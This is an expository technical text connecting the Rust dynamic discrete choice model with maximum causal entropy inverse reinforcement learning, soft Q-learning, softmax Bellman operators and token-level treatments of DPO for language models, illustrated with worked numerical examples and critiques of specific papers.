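Mai and Jaillet prove that with at least three actions, general regularizers allow strictly more kinds of behaviour than fixed shock distributions do. They also show that the two approaches become equivalent if the shocks may have any distribution in some set and the agent always receives the most favourable one. In one of their cases, the distribution of each action's shock is fixed, but the dependence between shocks is not. The agent does best by taking each action exactly when its shock is in the top fraction q(a) of its distribution. This is possible because the shocks can be arranged so that exactly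 one of them is in its top fraction at any time. The bonus is then the sum over actions of the average shock in the top fraction, weighted by q(a).

If each shock is uniform between −½ and ½, this bonus is ½(1 − Σ q(a)²), the Tsallis bonus that independent shocks could not produce. If each shock is exponential with mean 1, the bonus is 1 + H(q), and the choice probabilities are logit even though no shock is Gumbel. This is consistent with Yellott's theorem, which assumes independent shocks whose distribution does not depend on the utilities. Here the shocks depend on one another in a way that changes with the utilities.

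## How maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning reaches the same equations

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour. It assumes no utility shocks and, at the outset, no preference for randomness in the agent. It uses entropy only to choose among the many policies that fit the record. The chosen policy still follows the logit formula and solves the soft Bellman equation, and the calculation also produces the reward.

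### The problem

Let f(s,a) be the list of features of taking action a in state s, and let μ be the average total of each feature in the demonstrations. Over a fixed number of periods, Ziebart and colleagues look for the policy that solves

maximize E[ −Σ log π(a|s) ] subject to E[ Σ f(s,a) ] = μ,

where the sums run over periods and the transition probabilities are known. The quantity to maximize is the causal entropy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the task as estimating an unknown process, here the policy, from its interactions with a known one.

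Causal entropy conditions each action only on what the agent knows when it acts. The ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given the states also conditions each action on later states, which can reveal the action. In the accept-or-wait problem, if the offer is still open next period, the agent must have waited, so the actions have zero entropy given the full sequence of states, however randomly the agent chose them. Conditioning on more information never raises entropy on average, so causal entropy is never smaller than ordinary conditional entropy.

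The 2010 problem has no discounting, but later versions multiply period t's features and entropy by βᵗ, starting from t = 0. We can apply the discounted problem with β = 0.5 to the earlier demonstrators, who accept the offer half the time and whose discounted acceptances total 2/3. The table compares four policies with that total.

| Policy | Discounted acceptances | Discounted causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
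| Accept with probability 1/2 every period | 0.667 | 0.924 |
| Accept with probability 1/2, then 2/3, then never | 0.667 | 0.852 |
| Accept with probability 2/3, then never | 0.667 | 0.637 |
| Accept with probability 1/3, then for certain | 0.667 | 0.637 |

### From constraints to rewards

The standard way to handle the constraint is to attach a multiplier to each feature, which acts as a price for missing its target. Writing θ for the list of multipliers, the Lagrangian is

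Λ(π,θ) = E[ Σ βᵗ ( θ·f(s,a) − log π(a|s) ) ] − θ·μ,

where θ·f is the sum of the features weighted by their multipliers. For a fixed θ, the last term is a constant. What remains is the objective of an agent with reward θ·f(s,a) and an entropy bonus of weight 1. The multipliers have become reward weights.

We already know how to maximize this objective. By the variational identity, the best policy in each period is logit, and we can work backwards from the last period:

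Qₜ(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′),
Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp(Qₜ(s,a)),
πₜ(a|s) = exp(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s)),

with the value after the last period set to zero. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* obtains the same recursion by differentiating with respect to each action probability. Setting the derivative to zero makes log π(a|s) equal to the reward plus all expected future rewards and entropies, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

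We find θ by minimizing the dual function, V(s₀) − θ·μ, which is the largest value of the Lagrangian over policies. Here V(s₀) is the value of the starting state, averaged if that state varies. The gradient of the dual function is the expected total of each feature under the current policy minus the demonstrated total. In the accept-or-wait problem, θ is the worth w of the offer. At w = 0 the agent accepts with probability 0.382, so the discounted total is 0.553. This is below the demonstrated total of 0.667, so we raise w. The totals match at w = log 2 = 0.693, where the agent accepts half the time. The dual function is then 1.386 − 0.693 × 2/3 = 0.924, which is the entropy in the first row of the table.

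If the logit policy for some θ has the required feature totals, no other policy with those totals has higher entropy. This is because the logit policy maximizes the Lagrangian over all policies, and for every policy that matches the totals, the constraint terms cancel and the Lagrangian equals the entropy.

However, a suitable θ may not exist. If every demonstrator accepts at once, the total is 1, and only an infinite w would make the logit policy accept with probability 1. Ziebart and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every action has positive probability, and note that letting the totals differ slightly from the data also avoids the problem. If we require a total of at least 0.95 instead of 1, the solution is w = 4.603, with an acceptance probability of 0.905.

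### The match with the Rust model

In the 2010 paper, the recursion is written in terms of numbers Z, whose logarithms are the soft values, and "softmax" means log-sum-exp, not the logit formula.

| Maximum causal entropy, 2010 | Rust model |
|---|---|
| Multipliers θ | Parameters of a reward r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) |
| log Z of a state and action | Choice-specific value Q(s,a) |
| log Z of a state | Integrated value V(s) |
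| Minus the log probability of an action | Mean shock on the action when the agent takes it |
| Entropy weight of 1 | Shock scale σ of 1 |
| Fixed last period, no discounting | Usually no last period, β below 1 |

A linear reward can represent any function of state and action if each state-action pair has its own feature, but this requires estimating a separate weight for each pair from the data.

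The choice of entropy weight is also arbitrary here. Maximizing σ times the entropy under the same constraints selects the same policy and multiplies every θ by σ, so the offer would be worth 0.693σ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* sets the scale to 1 for this reason and describes that as standard practice in both literatures. When the agent's reward is known, however, a larger entropy weight makes behaviour more random.

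The horizon makes a larger difference to the mathematics. With a fixed last period, the values and the policy depend on the date, as they would in a Rust model with the same last period. Without one, we drop the time subscripts, which gives the soft Bellman equation with σ = 1. The entropy of a whole path then generally grows without limit, so we can't use it. Discounted causal entropy stays finite, since it cannot exceed log n/(1 − β) with n actions. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, credit Zhou and colleagues with extending the causal-entropy principle to the infinite horizon in 2018. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages per period.

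The recursion also covers continuous actions if we replace the sum in log-sum-exp with an integral. The solution has a closed form when rewards are quadratic and dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise. Ziebart and colleagues used this form in their simulated helicopter experiment. Because the true cost there was quadratic, matching the demonstrations' quadratic features was enough to match their expected cost.

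### Is the problem convex?

The 2010 paper calls the problem convex, while the primer calls it "not convex in general". Both are right because they write the problem in different variables. A maximization problem is convex if its objective is concave and the average of any two solutions that meet the constraints also meets them.

The primer's variables are the separate action probabilities in each period. Of the last two policies in the table, one accepts with probability 2/3 in the first period and never in the second, and the other accepts with probability 1/3 in the first period and for certain in the second. Averaging the two policies' probabilities gives 1/2 in each period. The discounted number of acceptances is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, which violates the constraint. This happens because the chance of accepting in the second period is a product of two variables, the probability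 of waiting in the first period and the probability of accepting after waiting.

The 2010 proof uses these products as its variables. The product of the action probabilities along a path, each conditioned only on the past, is the causally conditioned probability of the actions. Expected features are linear in this probability. If we average these products for the same two policies, the chance of accepting is 1/2 in the first period and 1/3 in the second, so the discounted total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.667. The second row of the table shows the resulting policy, whose entropy of 0.852 is higher than that of either policy we averaged. Some of the confusion may come from the 2010 paper, which lists the separate probabilities under the maximization sign but uses the products in the proof.

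There are far too many paths to use these products in a computation. Instead, Anahtarci and colleagues, following Zhou and colleagues, use the discounted frequency ν(s,a) with which the agent visits s and takes a. These frequencies satisfy linear accounting equations, because the agent can enter a state only from the initial distribution or from another state. The expected features are linear in ν, and the causal entropy,

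−Σ ν(s,a) log( ν(s,a) / Σ ν(s,b) ),

with the inner sum over actions b, is concave in it. The policy is ν(s,a) divided by the inner sum. This convex form guarantees that the dual function's minimum equals the highest attainable entropy, at least when some policy with all probabilities positive matches the features. It therefore justifies the primer's use of the dual despite the non-convexity in π.

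*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) says that maximizing causal entropy leads to a convex problem, while maximizing the entropy of the whole process is non-convex even when the agent observes the state. However, if the transition probabilities are known, maximizing the joint entropy of states and actions is also convex when written in terms of the visit frequencies ν(s,a). Random transitions add the term Σ ν(s,a)H(p(·|s,a)) to the causal entropy, and this term is linear in ν, so it does not affect convexity.

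### The likelihood and its time weights

An econometrician would estimate θ by maximum likelihood. To compare the two methods, we multiply the log probability of the choice in period t by βᵗ and add up over a path. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) when σ = 1, the sum is

Σ βᵗ [ θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) + β Σ p(s′|sₜ,aₜ)V(s′) − V(sₜ) ].

The expected next value in period t has weight βᵗ⁺¹. In the following period, V(sₜ₊₁) appears with the same weight and a minus sign. If the recorded transitions follow p, the two cancel on average, leaving

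θ·μ − V(s₀).

The weighted likelihood is minus the dual function, so its gradient is the discounted observed feature totals minus the discounted expected totals. Maximizing it therefore gives the same θ as maximizing causal entropy. It is also concave in θ, because V(s₀) is the maximum over policies of expressions linear in θ, and such a maximum is convex.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves this duality for an infinite horizon. Its theorem states that the maximized log-likelihood equals the maximized entropy, but it should say the negative of the entropy. For the demonstrators who accept half the time, the weighted log-likelihood is −0.924 and the entropy is 0.924. The paper also shows that the gradient formula holds for nonlinear rewards if we replace each feature with the derivative of the reward with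 respect to the corresponding parameter, although the entropy argument for the model then no longer applies, as the primer points out.

The same cancellation explains a guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues prove for β = 1. Suppose a forecaster must predict each action, and its loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the action that occurred. If the forecaster uses the maximum-entropy policy, its expected loss is V(s₀) − θ·μ for every agent policy with the observed feature totals. Any other forecast does worse when the agent follows the maximum-entropy policy, so the maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case loss. The same holds in our example with discounted losses, where a forecast of 1/2 every period has an expected loss of 0.924 against all four policies in the table.

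Rust's likelihood gives every period a weight of 1. If β is also 1, as in the 2010 problem, the identity holds. If β is below 1, the next value enters with weight β in one period and −1 in the next, so the cancellation is incomplete. Write F(s) for the expected discounted features from state s onwards, which is the gradient of V(s). For a record that runs until the problem ends, the gradient of the unweighted log-likelihood is on average

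Σ f(sₜ,aₜ) − F(s₀) − (1 − β) Σ F(sₜ),

where the last sum starts at t = 1. This is generally not the difference between observed and expected discounted features. Rawat and Rust attach that discounted difference to the unweighted likelihood, which is a mistake when β is below 1. The primer includes the weights and explains that the result is then an ordinary likelihood only at β = 1.

Suppose ten people face the accept-or-wait problem, and five accept in the first period, one in the second and four in the third. They make 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 decisions, of which 10 are acceptances.

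| | Weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | 6.5 | 10 |
| Decisions | 13.5 | 19 |
| Estimated probability of accepting | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| Estimated worth of the offer | 0.583 | 0.853 |
| Implied discounted acceptances per person | 0.650 | 0.690 |

The observed discounted total is 0.650 per person, which only the weighted estimate matches. The unweighted estimate instead gives each decision the same weight and, at the states people reached, matches the discounted features that follow their chosen actions to those the model expects.

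If the model is correct, the discount-weighted and unweighted estimates both converge to the true reward as the number of people grows, because the model correctly predicts the average choice in every period. The unweighted estimate is more precise because later choices are no less informative about preferences, even though the agent cares less about later periods. When people accept half the time and the discount factor β is 0.5, weighting raises the large-sample variance of the estimated acceptance probability by 29 percent. If the model is wrong, the two methods can converge to different rewards.

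The unweighted likelihood satisfies the identity in one other case, when states and actions have the same distribution in every period. The choice terms then have the same average in every period, so the weights only rescale the expected likelihood, provided we also use that distribution for the starting state. This might hold for a long record of a settled fleet of buses, but not for a new fleet, in which every bus starts with zero mileage.

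Random transitions cause a further difference in small samples. Suppose twenty people may apply for a prize, each applicant wins with known probability 1/2, and winning is the only feature. Ten apply and six win. To match the six wins, the model must set the probability of applying to 0.6, since 0.6 × 1/2 = 6/20. The choice likelihood depends only on who applied, so maximizing it gives 0.5. If all twenty had applied and twelve had won, no policy could match the number of wins. The primer notes that the two methods are only approximately equivalent in finite samples, because recorded transitions may not follow p exactly.

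### Entropy over whole paths

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues defined probabilities for whole paths instead of actions. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For random transitions, they multiplied that exponential by the transition probabilities along the path, as an approximation for cases where the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

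To find the probability of an action under this formula, we add up the probabilities of all paths that begin with it. Working backwards, and leaving out discounting, we get

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ p(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)).

The expected next value is replaced by a log-mean-exp, the logarithm of the average of the exponentiated next-state values. If an action leads to a single known state, this equals V(s′), and the 2008 and 2010 methods agree. If the possible next states differ in value, the log-mean-exp is greater than their average value.

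A gamble that leads to a value of 2 or −2 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, but its log-mean-exp is log(½e² + ½e⁻²) = 1.325. Under the 2008 formula, a person choosing between this gamble and a sure 0 would take the gamble 79 percent of the time, and those who took it would win 98 percent of the time. The 2010 paper explains the error as letting the agent choose the next state, with log p(s′|s,a) added as a penalty. A good outcome with probability 1/2 then lowers the value by only 0.693, so a large enough prize makes almost any risk attractive.

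The primer gives a simplified version of an example from Ziebart's thesis. A safe route leads to a reward of 1 after one intermediate stop. A shortcut arrives one period sooner but has a 50 percent chance of ending in a reward of −100 instead. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, but the 2008 formula gives it a value of 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. The safe route is worth β, so for β below 0.307 the formula makes the shortcut the more likely choice. If the reward at the destination were 10, the same would be true for any β below 0.931.

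A second bias is easy to confuse with this one. If we keep the true transition probabilities but choose the policy that maximizes the joint entropy of states and actions, the agent earns a bonus for the randomness of the transitions as well as for its own. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies towards unpredictable states. Rawat and Rust attribute the risk-seeking bias of the 2008 method to this bonus, but the two biases differ in size. For a fifty-fifty gamble, the entropy bonus is log 2, or 0.693, whatever the stakes. The 2008 method's log-mean-exp for such a gamble between 200 and −200 is 199.3.

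| | Value of the gamble between 2 and −2 | Probability of taking it over a sure 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 0 | 0.500 |
| Joint entropy with true transitions | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 2008 formula | 1.325 | 0.790 |

Only causal entropy agrees with the Rust model. An agent in that model maximizes expected utility and learns the next state only after acting, so it values the gamble at its average. The choice of formula also affects the inferred reward. If people take the gamble half the time, the Rust model implies that they are indifferent to it apart from the shocks, whereas the 2008 formula implies that they dislike it by 1.325.

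None of this affected the taxi study, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh's roads as a deterministic network of more than 300,000 segments. On 7,403 test trips, the predicted route covered on average 78.8 percent of the distance of the driver's route, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that picks the fastest route. Only 53.0 percent of the predictions matched at least 90 percent of the driver's route, although Rawat and Rust describe the 78.8 percent average as predicting nearly 80 percent of paths correctly.

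The 2010 paper compared the two approaches in a simulated chase with random transitions on a four-by-four grid. Three agents took turns trying to move, and each agent's attempts succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. Ziebart and colleagues generated the moves from optimal policies that looked ahead a random number of steps, so neither model was exactly right. Across six versions of the game, the causal-entropy model consistently predicted the agents' moves better.

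## Soft Q-learning and similar-looking softmax rules

Soft Q-learning is an ordinary reinforcement learning method, in which the researcher knows the reward and the agent has to find good behaviour, usually without knowing the transition probabilities. It still solves the same soft Bellman equation as the Rust model, so it arrives at the same Q. Several other methods also put Q-values into the softmax formula but get different results.

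### Learning from sampled transitions

Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q(s,a) for every state and action. Each time the agent takes a in s and arrives in s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r(s,a) + β max over b of Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ],

where η is a step size between 0 and 1. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with log-sum-exp:

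Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r(s,a) + βσ log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/σ) − Q(s,a) ].

In the accept-or-wait problem with an offer worth 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 1, suppose both estimates start at 0 and η is 0.5. Accepting once moves Q(accept) to 0.5. Waiting then has a target of 0.5 × log(exp(0.5) + 1) = 0.487, so Q(wait) moves to 0.244. With repeated updates, Q(accept) approaches 1 and Q(wait) approaches 0.799.

The transition probabilities do not appear in the update because s′ is sampled from them. The average change in the estimates is zero for every state and action only when they solve the soft Bellman equation in its Q form. That equation has one solution, which is also the choice-specific value in a Rust model with the same r, p and β and mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale σ.

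The Q form suits sampling because the average over next states is the outermost operation, so a single sampled s′ gives the right answer on average. In the V form, the average over next states is inside the logarithm. Replacing that average with one sampled next state per action would overstate V on average, as if the agent saw where each action led before choosing.

Haarnoja and colleagues' 2017 theorem covers exact iteration, which updates every state and action at once, though Rawat and Rust credit them with showing convergence with probability 1. For a finite table, the standard proof for ordinary Q-learning extends to the sampled version, because it needs the maximum only to make the update a contraction, and log-sum-exp does this too. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Neither result covers the neural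 network that Haarnoja and colleagues used to represent Q.

Haarnoja and colleagues also work with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so log-sum-exp becomes the logarithm of an integral. To estimate it, they draw actions from some density q, average exp(Q(s,a)/σ)/q(a) over the draws, and take σ times the logarithm. If q is the softmax policy π, every draw gives the same ratio, exp(V(s)/σ), because Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action, so one draw would be enough. With any other q, an estimate from finitely many draws is too low on average. They therefore train a second network to produce actions that approximately follow the softmax policy.

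### Exploration with a known reward

Ordinary Q-learning needs a separate rule for exploration, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find out that another one is better. A common rule is to pick a random action with some small probability, but then the agent follows a different policy from the one it is learning. The soft Q-learning policy already gives every action positive probability.

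Haarnoja and colleagues tested whether this helps in simulated tasks where several approaches look equally good at first, comparing soft Q-learning with DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy. In one task, a swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction, plus a larger reward for crossing a finish line that lay only ahead. All soft Q-learning policies ended up swimming forward, while 20 percent of DDPG policies settled on swimming backward. In another task, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze in which one of two similar passages was blocked. All soft Q-learning policies found the open passage, compared with 60 percent of DDPG policies. Both methods also added random noise to their actions, so the entropy term was not the only source of exploration.

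Rawat and Rust seem too generous when they say that soft Q-learning resolved the conflict between exploring and exploiting. In the accept-or-wait problem, the agent loses 0.290 in discounted reward by randomizing, and it keeps randomizing at the same rate after it has learned the values. An engineer can lower σ once training has gone far enough, or use the action with the highest Q.

In soft Q-learning, the engineer sets both the reward and σ, and the policy does not have to match a demonstrator's choices. An econometrician cannot freely set the reward or σ. In the bus study, σ measures how much Zurcher knew that Rust did not, and the data identify rewards only relative to σ. A reinforcement learning researcher can also generate millions of trajectories under any policy, which Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence", whereas Rust had only Zurcher's records. An econometrician could still use soft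 Q-learning inside an estimation routine, to compute Q for each candidate reward when the state space is too large for exact methods.

### Softmax of ordinary values

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assume that an expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/σ). This looks like the Rust model's choice rule, but Q* comes from the ordinary Bellman equation, which uses a maximum rather than a log-sum-exp. They interpret 1/σ as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

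In the accept-or-wait problem, Q* is 1 for accepting and 0.5 for waiting, so the softmax of Q* gives a 0.622 probability of accepting, compared with 0.550 in the Rust model. The Rust probability is lower because expected future shocks add 0.299 to the value of waiting and nothing to the value of accepting. The softmax of Q* describes an agent that responds to this period's shocks but expects no future ones.

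This oversight reduces the agent's payoff only slightly. If the shocks keep arriving, an agent that accepts with probability 0.622 gets 1.584 instead of 1.598. However, the two choice rules can differ greatly when the agent is patient. With β = 0.95, the Rust model gives an acceptance probability of 0.138 and the softmax of Q* gives 0.512. The two rules agree if every action gives access to the same future shocks, as in a single choice.

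The choice of rule also changes the offer value we infer from people's choices. If seven of ten people accept and β is 0.5, we infer a value of 2.051 under the Rust model. Under the softmax of Q*, waiting is worth 0.5w when the offer w is positive, so accepting is worth 0.5w more than waiting. Setting 0.5w = log(0.7/0.3) gives w = 1.695.

Ramachandran and Amir calculate the posterior, the probability of each reward given the data, by multiplying the prior by exp(Σ Q*(s,a)/σ), summed over the recorded choices. They treat the rest of the likelihood as a constant, but the denominators of the softmax probabilities also depend on the reward. In our example the sum is 7w + 3 × 0.5w = 8.5w, which grows without limit as w increases. With a uniform prior, the most probable offer would be the largest one the prior allows, even though three people turned the offer down. Including the denominators restores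 the peak at 1.695.

In reinforcement learning, the softmax of ordinary values is called Boltzmann exploration. Haarnoja and colleagues say that Boltzmann exploration considers entropy only at the current step, while their soft Q-learning agent also seeks out states where it will have many good options later.

### Averaging instead of log-sum-exp

Another approach applies the softmax to the Q-values and uses the resulting probabilities to average them:

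V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a).

For utilities 1 and 0 with σ = 1, this average is 0.731, while log-sum-exp is 1.313. The difference of 0.582 is the entropy, which equals the average shock on the chosen action. The averaging rule leaves out what the agent gains from its shocks.

This calculation is right if the random choices are mistakes. In the accept-or-wait problem, the rule gives V = 0.786 and an acceptance probability of q = 0.647. These values satisfy V = 2q/(1 + q), the earlier formula for an agent that accepts at random. The agent anticipates its own future errors, which answers Rust's objection to adding errors to an optimal rule.

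| Value of the next state | V, for β = 0.5 | Probability of accepting, for β = 0.5 | Probability of accepting, for β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp of Q (Rust model, soft Q-learning) | 1.598 | 0.550 | 0.138 |
| Maximum of Q (Ramachandran and Amir) | 1 | 0.622 | 0.512 |
| Softmax average of Q | 0.786 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

The averaging rule has a defect that the others, including log-sum-exp, lack. The softmax average can change by more than the largest change in its inputs. With σ = 1 and utilities 3 and 0, it equals 2.858. If the first utility rises to 3.1 and the second falls to −0.1, it becomes 2.975, a change of 0.117, although each input moved by only 0.1. Lowering the second utility makes the agent choose that action less often, which raises the average.

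With two actions, the average changes by at most 1.2 times the largest change in the inputs. Multiplying by β still shrinks errors if β is below about 0.83, but the contraction argument fails for larger β. With more actions, the factor can be larger than 1.2.

An agent can stay, which pays 0.2 and gives it the same choice next period, or leave, which pays 0 and ends the problem. With β = 0.98 and σ = 1, the equation has three solutions. At V = 0.325, the agent leaves 37 percent of the time. It expects to leave by mistake soon, which makes staying worth little and the mistake frequent. At V = 9.977, staying is so valuable that the agent leaves only about once in 20,000 periods. The third solution, V = 2.849, lies between these two. Repeatedly applying the equation leads to 0.325 from a starting guess of 0 and to 9.977 from a guess of 10. The soft Bellman equation for the same problem has only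 one solution, V = 10.002.

In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believe was the first example of this kind, although Littman had shown twenty years earlier that the averaging rule need not be a contraction. Their problem has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. They ran SARSA, which updates Q(s,a) towards r plus β times the estimate for the agent's next action. If the agent follows a softmax policy, the expected value of that estimate is the softmax average. The estimates never settled because random updates kept moving them between the two solutions.

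As a replacement, Asadi and Littman propose "mellowmax", σ log( (1/n) Σ exp(x(a)/σ) ), where n is the number of actions. This is log-sum-exp minus σ log n, so it has the same contraction property. But SARSA needs a policy whose average Q equals the mellowmax, and the softmax with the same σ gives a different average. For utilities 1 and 0 with σ = 1, mellowmax is 0.620, so the policy must take the first action with probability 0.620 instead of the softmax's 0.731. Asadi and Littman therefore compute a separate temperature for each state.

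The averaging rule can still be useful. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that deep Q-networks had higher test scores when their update targets used this rule instead of the maximum, and that better exploration did not cause the improvement. One plausible reason is that the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the softmax average is lower.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

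Subtracting σ log n from log-sum-exp is a special case of penalizing an agent for departing from a reference policy π₀. As we saw, a penalty of σ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀ has the same effect as an entropy bonus plus σ log π₀(a|s) added to the reward. We can equally attach that term to the shocks. The agent then behaves like one in a Rust model whose shock on action a is Gumbel with scale σ and mean σ log π₀(a|s). Keeping this term out of Q gives

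V(s) = σ log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/σ),
π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ ).

Garg and colleagues use this form. If every action has the same Q, the agent follows π₀ and V equals that common Q. With utilities of 1 and 0, σ = 1, and reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.232, and V is 0.159.

In Yellott's tray of drinks, k identical cups are equivalent to one cup with its shock shifted up by σ log k. Reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore equivalent to one copy of the first action and nine of the second, with σ log 10 subtracted from every shock. An action with reference probability zero has no copies, so the agent never takes it, however large its reward.

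A uniform π₀ gives mellowmax. Until the problem ends, a mellowmax agent receives σ log n less in every period than an agent with mean-zero shocks. This changes behaviour when an action ends the problem, because taking that action avoids the later losses. In the accept-or-wait problem with β = 0.5, the acceptance probability rises from 0.550 with mean-zero shocks to 0.653 with mellowmax.

### Language models, one token at a time

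Developers often train language models with a penalty of this type. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses people would prefer, while penalizing departures from an earlier version of the model.

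Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set this up as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. There is no discounting, and the process stops at a token that marks the end of the response. The logits, the numbers to which the model applies the softmax, then play the role of soft Q-values, provided Q includes the reference term:

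Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + σ log π₀(a|s) + V(s′).

Since σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), we can solve for the reward on each token:

σ log( π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

When we add this up over a response, each V cancels with the next, and only the value of the prompt remains:

Σ σ log( π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ) = Σ r(s,a) − V(prompt).

Two responses to the same prompt share V(prompt), so the difference between their total rewards equals the difference between their totals on the left. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on this equality. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in rewards, and fits the model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The original 2023 derivation treated the whole response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO also works token by token.

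Suppose a response has two tokens, each of them A or B, and π₀ gives both probability ½. The response AA earns a reward of 2 after its last token, and all other responses earn 0. With σ = 1, the state after a first A has value 1.434, the state after a first B has value 0, and the prompt has value 0.954. The trained model writes A first with probability 0.807, and then a second A with probability 0.881. The log-ratios for these tokens are 0.479 and 0.566, which add up to 2 − 0.954. The first A has a positive log-ratio because it makes the reward possible, even though the reward arrives only after the second A.

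Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few examples that they inspected by eye.

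They also tested a prediction about search. By the same cancellation, the most probable response under the trained model is the one with the highest total of r + σ log π₀. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 10 to 15 percent more often when the search kept the five most probable partial responses at each step instead of sampling one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the gains shrank.

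They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true, but we learn little about the model from it, because it holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained one. Given any logits, we can compute V by log-sum-exp and solve the equation above for r. The individual token rewards are also partly arbitrary. Adding a constant c(s) to all logits in state s leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if we read Q directly from the logits, it adds c(s) − c(s′) to the reward for each token.

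*ShiQ* (2025) applies these formulas by treating a language model's logits as Q-values and training the model to satisfy the regularized Bellman equation, with changes to save memory. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 result about models trained only to predict the next token. If the training text came from near-optimal writers, the logits are the optimal Q-function for a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and inverting the soft Bellman equation gives an "endogenous" reward.

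A simpler variant rewards each token with its log probability under a model fine-tuned on good examples. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that this biases training towards trivial text. The soft Bellman equation explains why. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy for this reward is the fine-tuned model, because every state has value log Σ π(a|s) = 0. Without the bonus, the best policy always produces the most probable response. The paper's correction starts by comparing the fine-tuned model with a general model, much like the log-ratio with π₀.

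Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, apply maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to worked solutions in mathematics and coding to learn a reward for each token. The gradient has the usual form, except that derivatives of a neural-network reward replace the features. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so they sample solutions from the current policy and weight each by exp(total reward)/π(solution). They use the whole-path formula from 2008, but its risk-seeking bias does not arise here because adding a token to a text is deterministic. Their method outperformed other ways of learning such rewards on seven benchmarks, using base models of 3 and 4 billion parameters.

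*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the link between policy and Q more loosely, as a reason to look for neurons that predict whether an answer will be correct. It explicitly presents the link as motivation, not proof, which is appropriate because the formula does not specify how a network computes its logits.

### Gumbel errors in the estimates

Extreme Q-learning, the method of Garg and colleagues, also starts from Gumbel variables, but treats them as errors in the learner's estimates of Q rather than as part of the payoff. Suppose a learner has estimates Q(s,a) + e(a), with independent mean-zero Gumbel errors of scale 1, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the true values are 1 and 0, it picks the first action with probability 0.731, as would a person whose utility shocks have the same distribution. The sum Q(s,a) + e(a) for the chosen action averages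 1.313 in both cases. The person receives that full amount on average, but the learner receives only 0.731, so it overestimates the value of its choice by 0.582. Log-sum-exp is therefore the true value under utility shocks, but under estimation errors it overestimates the true value, which is the softmax average of Q.

Garg and colleagues argue that estimation errors should be roughly Gumbel because Q-learning repeatedly takes maxima, and the maximum of many independent draws with exponential tails approaches a Gumbel distribution. They found that the errors of one deep learning algorithm on a simulated running task were skewed and fitted a Gumbel distribution better than a normal one. The theoretical argument is weaker than this result suggests. Each update takes a maximum over the actions in one state and then averages over next states, rather than taking the maximum of ever more draws.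 Errors in a neural network are also correlated across states and actions, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. They also wrongly claim that the argument covers all bounded errors, since the maximum of many uniform draws approaches a different distribution.

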